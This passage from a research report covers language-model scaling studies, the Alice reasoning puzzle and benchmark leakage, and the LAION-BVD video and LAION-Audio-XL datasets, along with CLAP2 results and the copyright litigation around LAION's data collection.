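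Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found out why the two disagreed. They reproduced the OpenAI result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected one thing at a time. The whole project took more than 900 training runs. On RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text, the exponent changed like this:

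| Step | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduce the OpenAI setup | 0.835 |
| Count the cost of the model's last layer | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 |
| Fit the fall in learning rate to each run's length | 0.571 |
| Tune batch size and other settings, with a constant rate | 0.497 |

Leaving out the last layer understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models but by about 90% for the smallest. OpenAI's warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, lasted 1.57 billion tokens. That was more text than some small models should have trained on in total, so they needed extra text to get past it. The fixed batch size also left small models with only a few hundred adjustments. Each fault distorted the small end of the curve and made large models look like the better use of extra compute.

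DeepMind's researchers had blamed the way OpenAI lowered the learning rate. Porian and colleagues showed that this mattered little, since their final setup reached an exponent of 0.497 without lowering the learning rate. A second text collection gave nearly the same sequence of exponents, ending at 0.518.

The lab had a small part in this work. Jitsev was the only one of the five authors from Jülich, and Porian was then at Tel Aviv University.

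### Baselines and recipes for open language models

The open-sci-ref models, which Jitsev and his co-authors released in 2025, are baselines for this kind of comparison. A researcher with a new dataset or training method can compare results against them at several scales without first training a full set of comparison models. Ajroldi and colleagues used earlier work by Nezhurina, evidently the open-sci-ref study, in this way for OpenEuroLLM. They built similar models and chose the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, a collection of web text, as training data because it had done well in that earlier work.

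Their August 2026 paper gives rules for setting the learning rate $\eta$ and the batch size $b$ before an expensive run. They trained models of 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens and held back the largest as a test. For the best pair of settings they found:

$$b^{*} = 0.000099\,N^{0.145}D^{0.460}, \qquad \eta^{*} = 0.371\,N^{-0.417}D^{0.0862}$$

Doubling the training text raises the best batch size by about 38% and the best learning rate by 6%. Doubling the model size raises the best batch size by about 11% and lowers the best learning rate by 25%. Earlier advice from Porian and colleagues based the batch size on model size alone, but the two studies roughly agree on how the learning rate should fall as models grow.

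On the held-back model, the predictions differed from the best tested values by an average of 37% for the learning rate and 22% for the batch size. Neighbouring test values were a factor of two apart, so the best tested values were only rough estimates of the optimum. Measured against a smooth surface fitted through the same data, the average errors were 28% and 10%.

The formulas apply only when a team can choose both the batch size and the learning rate. In practice the hardware often dictates the batch size, and then the best learning rate falls with more text instead of rising. Ajroldi and colleagues suggest that the rate rises in the joint formula because more text favours larger batches, which in turn favour a higher rate.

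They also found that lowering the learning rate at the end helps some runs more than others, depending on model size, amount of text and both settings. So although the constant rate behind the image-text study's 98% saving preserved the ranking of CLIP and MaMMUT, it could reverse the ranking of more closely matched models. Jitsev was one of seven authors and again the only one from Jülich.

### The Alice puzzle

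A fair comparison also needs a test that measures what it should. The lab's best-known challenge to existing tests is a puzzle for children. Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is 7, because Alice is also his sister. In general, it is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, however many brothers she has.

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) tested the leading models of the time on four versions of the puzzle with different numbers. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini and open models from Meta and Mistral. Each combination of model, version and prompt style had at least 30 trials. Most models were right less than 20% of the time, and many were never right. Wrong answers often came with confident, plausible explanations, and asking the models to check their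 work didn't help. On a harder version with cousins, uncles and aunts, the accuracy of even GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus fell almost to zero.

All four authors gave a Jülich affiliation. Lucia Cipolina-Kun, who was also at the University of Bristol, had a grant for a research stay at Jülich. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *AI study reveals dramatic LLMs reasoning breakdown* (2024) presented the result to the public as a dramatic failure on simple logic. The paper argued more broadly that standard benchmarks had overstated the models' ability to reason, since models with high scores on school and university problems failed a puzzle far below that level.

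A revised version, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), reports average success rates of 59% for GPT-4o, 51% for Claude 3 Opus and 48% for GPT-4. It shifts the emphasis from these averages to how much success rates vary between variations of the problem. GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had 4 brothers and 1 sister and nearly always wrong when she had 4 sisters and 1 brother, although a person who understands one variation can solve the other.

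### Explanations and objections

*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes the failure to models not changing viewpoint. To answer correctly, a model must stop treating Alice as the person who has sisters and start treating her as one of the sisters. The control questions in the Alice study do not rule out this explanation. Models did well when asked how many girls there were in total, so they could count Alice as a girl. They also did well when asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, but Alice has the same number, so a model could answer correctly without changing viewpoint.

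The large swings between versions are harder to explain this way, because every version needs the same change. Nezhurina and colleagues argue instead that the models failed to recognise the same problem when its numbers changed. This fits the swings better, though it mostly describes the failure rather than explaining it.

The swings remained when the team replaced siblings with male and female friends and stated that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and with nobody outside the group. The team made this change because the original wording could also be blamed for the swings, since siblings don't always share both parents.

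A bigger weakness is that the evidence is narrow. The team concedes that its puzzles lack variety and notes that strong models such as GPT-4o did well when Mirzadeh and colleagues varied the problems in GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics questions. The Alice puzzle proves that a model can score high on benchmarks and still fail at something basic, but it cannot show how common such failures were. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found failures on other easy problems a year later, which makes it less likely that Alice was an isolated case.

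The team suspects that benchmarks miss this because test questions leaked into training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the puzzle became public, solved the original almost every time but did badly on a close variant that was not yet public. To see whether leakage could produce this pattern, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on examples of the original puzzle. Its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions, but it still failed the variant. Leakage could therefore account for Claude's result, but only Anthropic could check whether the puzzle was in the training data.

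### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better. To limit the effect of leakage, Nezhurina and colleagues tested them on the friends version and two harder puzzles. Averaged over all three, OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% with only small swings, while the largest conventional models stayed below 20%. Open reasoning models fell in between or lower. This is how some of them did on the friends version and on MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics problems:

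| Model | MATH-500 | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

The test included OpenThoughts3-7B, which comes from a project the lab took part in. The 0.3% score in the last row is odd, because a model that reasons unreliably should succeed now and then. The score may instead mean that the model misread the question in the same way every time.

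*Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (2025) found a similar advance with different family puzzles. For families of ten, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.98 out of 1 at identifying aunts, and GPT-4o scored 0.02. For families of forty, both scored zero. Unlike the Alice versions, which are all equally hard, these puzzles become harder as the family grows.

All these scores are now out of date. The 2026 paper appeared in January, but its newest OpenAI model, o3-mini, dates from January 2025, and reasoning models have advanced a great deal since. The lasting contribution is the method of changing details that shouldn't matter in a problem and measuring the spread of scores as well as the average. It works on any model, and new versions of the problems are easy to make when old ones leak.

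### Tests for agents and games

Nezhurina and Jitsev also contributed to Terminal-Bench, a large joint project published in January 2026. It tests whether AI agents can complete practical command-line tasks. These tasks are closer to how people now use the models than a puzzle with a one-number answer.

The Scalable Learning and Multi-Purpose AI Lab has its own GitHub project, game_reasoning_arena, which evaluates language models by having them play strategic games. Games have an advantage over a fixed list of questions because an opponent's moves can lead to positions that no model has memorised.

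## Open video and audio datasets, 2026

In 2026 the lab and its partners turned from images to video and sound, where open data was much scarcer. Hochlehnert and colleagues presented LAION-BVD (Big Video Dataset) in August. It has 80 million videos, compared with about 7 million in InternVid, previously the largest open video dataset. LAION-Audio-XL, a collection of captioned sound clips, followed in November.

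### Building LAION-BVD

The video links came from Common Crawl, the web archive behind LAION-5B. The team worked in four steps:

1. They searched every crawl available in March 2024 and found 4.7 billion candidate video links. Keeping only YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion left 1.3 billion.
2. They tried to download 130 million of these videos, using 2,000 virtual servers, and got 80 million, with a total length of 13.5 million hours. About 97% came from YouTube.
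3. They took a random 2.4 million videos, dropped very short and very long ones, cut the rest wherever the scene changed and threw out clips in which nothing moved. This gave 55 million clips with an average length of 11 seconds.
4. Small AI models wrote the captions. Qwen3-VL-2B looked at up to 32 frames of each clip and described it in 20 words or less. Audio Flamingo 3 described the sound of 10 million clips in 10 words or less. A third model captioned 300 million still frames, which the team had taken from the raw videos separately.

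The raw collection is about 18 times as long as InternVid, but the clips with video captions total 168,000 hours, less than a quarter of InternVid's length. Captioning the rest would take a lot of compute. Captioning the still frames alone took 12,200 GPU hours, more than five times what the team used to train its image models.

A human check of 134 video captions and 134 audio captions found 79% of each accurate. Serious errors affected 2% of the video captions and 6% of the audio captions, though the samples are too small to estimate these rates precisely.

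The team applied no safety filter of its own when it collected the videos, reasoning that the platforms already moderate them. This choice is surprising after LAION-5B, and Hochlehnert and colleagues describe no check against the hash lists that LAION now recommends.

### Testing the video data

To test whether the clips are useful for training, the team used them to train ViCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes eight video frames instead of one image. They compared it with a ViCLIP model trained on 10 million filtered InternVid clips, using three tests of recognising actions and two of matching videos with texts.

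| Training data | Average score | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| InternVid, 10 million clips | 58.0 | 60.2 |
| LAION-BVD, 10 million clips | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| LAION-BVD, 50 million clips, longer training | 62.0 | 62.6 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues give the gain as 3.3 points in their release announcement, which is the difference between the first two rows before merging. Merging means averaging the weights of the finished video model with those of the CLIP model it started from. InternVid's published results used merging, and when each model is merged this way, the gain falls to 2.1 points.

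Even that may overstate what the videos contribute. Both models had the same number of clips and amount of training, but the team used a ready-made InternVid model and tuned the learning rate for each training run of its own. It also chose the best of five merging ratios for its own models and kept InternVid's at one half. InternVid dates from 2023, so its captions come from older models. A cleaner test would caption both sets of videos with the same model and train on both in the same way.

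Using 50 million clips instead of 10 million for the same length of training raised the average slightly, by 0.6 points over five repeated runs (95% interval 0.4 to 0.8). About 6% of the videos in each matching test also appeared in the training data, but removing them hardly changed the scores.

The sound from the videos was about as useful for training as an older LAION audio collection. The largest CLAP model scored 46.8 when trained on the video sound and 44.8 on the older collection. Adding the carefully curated AudioSet to the older collection raised the model's score to 56.6.

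The still frames gave the most lopsided result. These are the scores of a mid-sized CLIP model, ViT-B/16, after 300 million samples seen:

| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | MS-COCO, finding the image for a caption |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-BVD frames | 28% | 63% |
| Re-LAION | 51% | 53% |
| DataComp | 58% | 52% |

The captions seem to cause most of the ImageNet gap. When the team replaced DataComp's web texts with captions from the model that had described the video frames, a smaller CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 40% to 23%, while its retrieval score rose from 33% to 42%. The same design trained on video frames reached 19% on ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy may have fallen because the generated captions name ImageNet's classes less often. The class names occur 141 million times in a DataComp sample of 300 million texts, but only 21 million times in the frame captions.

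Wording is evidently one of the data properties that the OpenCLIP study could not identify. Machine-written captions describe a whole scene, which suits retrieval, while web texts more often name the exact thing in the picture.

### Building LAION-Audio-XL

Wijngaard and colleagues began with 1.48 billion sound clips from 425 sources, 316 of them academic datasets. Of these clips, 1.18 billion came from about 33 million YouTube videos, which the team split at silences.

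They first removed silent and unreadable files, 151 million exact copies and about 19 million near-copies. They also removed any recordings they found that appear in the benchmarks they planned to use. This left 1.28 billion clips, three quarters of them speech. To get a more varied mix, they trained a classifier to sort clips into 3,718 categories, then thinned out the common kinds while protecting rare sounds, languages and animal species.

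From that selection of 500 million clips, they kept the 365 million that last 30 seconds or less. Training on these alone scored 4.1 points higher than training on clips of up to two minutes, with 3.5 times less compute. Two AI models captioned 94% of the selection, with a short and a long caption for each clip, and caption length made no measurable difference.

The final open dataset contains about 1.4 million hours of sound, while some developers report training audio models on private collections of more than 100 million hours.

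### What CLAP2 does well and badly

The team used the dataset to train CLAP2, a family of five models with 27 million to 340 million parameters. The main test was MAEB-30, a benchmark of 30 audio tasks. This is how the largest model, CLAP2-L, compares with some others, in percent:

| Model | Parameters | All tasks | Speech | Music | Other sound | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP2-L | 340 million | 53.6 | 54.6 | 76.2 | 27.9 | 10.0 |
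| LCO-Embedding-Omni-7B | 7.7 billion | 53.5 | 54.8 | 73.7 | 29.7 | 1.7 |
| GLAP | 855 million | 44.1 | 42.4 | 69.6 | 23.4 | 5.9 |
| M2D-CLAP | 199 million | 38.0 | 30.0 | 69.7 | 29.9 | 31.4 |
| TP-CLAP | 198 million | 37.2 | 28.6 | 67.0 | 33.3 | 23.0 |
| LAION-CLAP | 153 million | 35.2 | 26.4 | 68.4 | 28.3 | 19.6 |

CLAP2-L leads a model more than 20 times its size by 0.1 points, which is effectively a tie but still a strong result. It leads LAION-CLAP, its 2023 predecessor, by 18.4 points. About 17 of those points come from speech, which makes up 18 of the 30 tasks, and most of the rest come from music. On other sounds, such as those of the environment, CLAP2-L is slightly worse than LAION-CLAP. If speech, music and other sounds counted equally, the lead would shrink to about 12 points.

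CLAP2-L also does much worse than the older small models on clustering, where a model must group similar recordings without being told the categories. Wijngaard and colleagues play this down because other models with high overall scores also do poorly on clustering. That is true of the large models in the table, but the weakness still matters to someone who needs to sort unlabelled recordings.

The team tried a training mix with equal shares of speech, music and other sounds. The overall score fell from 43.0% to 41.7%, so they kept the original mix. The benchmark is heavy in speech, so the lower score doesn't show that the original mix is better for general use.

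### Larger models or more data?

On the CLAP2 curve, each doubling of compute cuts error by 3.9%, or about 1.8 points at the largest budget. The team tested the curve by fitting it without the runs above $10^{20}$ operations, and the resulting curve accurately predicted the five best of those runs.

The average combines kinds of sound that scaled differently. Results on speech and music were still improving at the largest budget, but the error on other sounds stopped falling at about $1.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, roughly a seventieth of what CLAP2-L used. More compute used in the same way would probably not fix the model's weakness on those other sounds.

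Wijngaard and colleagues also asked how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more training samples. For each of eight budgets, they picked the run with the lowest error and noted its model size $N$ and its number of samples seen $D$. Fitting a power law to each gave:

$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.405}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.583}$$

With ten times the compute $C$, the best model is about 2.5 times as large and is trained on about 3.8 times as many samples. The best number of samples grows 1.4 times as fast as the best model size, in the sense that its exponent is about 1.4 times as large. For language models, model size and number of samples should grow about equally.

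The team calls this result "indicative rather than definitive", mainly because only three of the eight optima lie inside the range it tested. At the three smallest budgets, the smallest model performed best, so a smaller one might have done better. At the two largest budgets, the best run used the maximum of 1.02 billion samples, so a smaller model with more samples might have done better. Both limits may therefore lead to an overestimate of the best model size. Their effects on the exponent partly cancel, because the first flattens the fitted line and the second steepens it.

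Taken at face value, the fit suggests that CLAP2-L is too large for the compute used to train it. For $10^{21}$ operations, close to what CLAP2-L used, the fitted optimum is about 180 million parameters and 1.8 billion samples. But that would take about five passes through the dataset, and research on language models suggests that repeated data loses value after about four. Larger compute budgets would also need more recordings.

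Runs of this size are practical only if adding GPUs speeds up training almost in proportion. This is difficult with CLAP because the GPUs must keep exchanging results to compare each clip with the whole batch. In a CLAP benchmark on JUPITER, each GPU processed 623.7 samples a second when 4 worked together and 544.6 when 512 did. That is a scaling efficiency of 87.3%, so 128 times as many GPUs did the work about 112 times as fast. At these rates, a run of 1.02 billion samples would take about an hour on 512 GPUs instead of nearly five days on 4.

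### What LAION released and what Grass does

The video announcement lists links, captions, metadata and code. LAION's *Dataset Versions* page also offers the 55 million clips, the audio clips and the 300 million frames as complete collections with media files, free to download from Hugging Face. This is a large change from LAION-5B, which contained only links to images.

The full 80 million videos are harder to get. LAION's *Access BVD-RAW* page restricts them to academic and non-commercial research, and applicants must name their institution, describe their project and accept the terms of use. After approval, the company Grass copies the chosen videos from its storage to the researcher's own. Access is free, but Grass may charge up to $2.50 per terabyte for the transfer. If an hour of video is about a gigabyte, copying everything would cost up to about $34,000, and storing it would cost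 much more.

Hochlehnert and colleagues downloaded the videos through a "residential proxy network", which sends requests through home internet connections so that they appear to come from many households instead of one data centre. They don't name the network, but it was probably Grass, which rewards people for sharing spare capacity on their home connections. Andrej Radonjic, a co-author of the video paper, works at Wynd Labs, the company that develops Grass.

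The project is meant to make research independent of companies, so its dependence on Grass to store the videos is a weak point. If Grass stopped storing them, new researchers would have only the links and the subsets on Hugging Face.

### The case for release and the objections

Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues argue on the project page for *LAION Big Video Dataset* that a few technology companies hold most large video datasets and the models trained on them, which limits independent research. They list reproducibility and safety analysis among the purposes of the release. Stored videos support reproducibility much better than links do. About 40% of the team's own downloads failed, and LAION-5B had already shrunk for its users as links died.

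Storing copies of the videos instead of links also strengthens the objections, because a copy survives after someone deletes the original from YouTube. The largest category in the dataset is "People & Blogs", at 22%, so many of the videos probably show private individuals. The team doesn't describe any attempt to ask uploaders or the people they filmed for permission.

The two datasets differ most in how they handle copyright. Wijngaard and colleagues used only YouTube videos that uploaders had released under a Creative Commons licence, which permits reuse. They release recordings only where the licence allows it and give links for the audio they crawled themselves. Hochlehnert and colleagues mention no such filter. Wijngaard and colleagues found about 33 million suitable videos, more than four times as many as InternVid has, so a large video dataset under the same rule looks feasible. It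 would be smaller than one without the rule, and perhaps less varied. A Creative Commons licence also does not address the privacy of the people in a video.

LAION limits the whole video dataset to research and forbids commercial use. One of the audio subsets, *BVD-A-1.7M*, has a matching non-commercial licence on its page. LAION can license its own captions this way, but not recordings that belong to other people. It asks users to respect creators' rights and the platforms' terms. That request is hard to reconcile with how the team got the videos, since YouTube's terms forbid automated downloading without permission.

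Only 58% of the videos have a language label, and about half of those are in English. Hochlehnert and colleagues warn that stereotypes and uneven coverage may carry over into models, but they don't measure either.

### What the courts have decided

German courts have so far sided with LAION over its older image dataset. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued because LAION had downloaded a preview of one of his pictures in 2021 to check whether it matched its description. The picture agency's website forbade access by bots. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces the Federal Court of Justice's account of the case. A Hamburg court dismissed the claim in 2024, and the appeal court agreed in December 2025, relying on two exceptions in German copyright law:

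- Anyone may copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved the right in machine-readable form. Kneschke had not shown that the agency's notice, written in ordinary language, was machine-readable in 2021.
- Research organisations with non-commercial aims may copy works for automated analysis in scientific research. The court counted LAION as one, even though companies can use its datasets.

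The law firm Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* notes that the ruling covers making a dataset but leaves open whether others may train generative models on it. The ruling is also not final. Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026) reported that the Federal Court of Justice took up the case on 3 September 2026, and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of its decision.

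A second case, a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google over its Gemini chatbot, may affect the outcome for AI training across the EU. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice that the questions about training were hypothetical because nothing suggested that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, but he answered them anyway. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he considers training usually legal under the general exception for automated analysis if the developer has lawful access to the works. The court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to.

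Lawful access could be the harder requirement for LAION-BVD to meet. In 2026, a Munich court ruled against Suno, an AI music company, in a case brought by the German collecting society GEMA. The court found that Suno had no lawful access to the songs because it had taken them from YouTube by getting around download restrictions, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). LAION, unlike Suno, is not a commercial company, so the result may differ. But the court's reasoning concerns how a developer gets its data, and LAION-BVD also comes mostly from YouTube.

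A win for LAION on 17 December would only partly help the video dataset. The image case concerns a temporary step in making a list of links, whereas LAION-BVD involves keeping and distributing copies. Grass's role is also new. The appeal court accepted LAION as a research organisation partly because commercial AI providers had no decisive influence on it. Storing the videos doesn't give Grass such influence, but a future claimant could question LAION's independence when a company supplies the infrastructure and a co-author.
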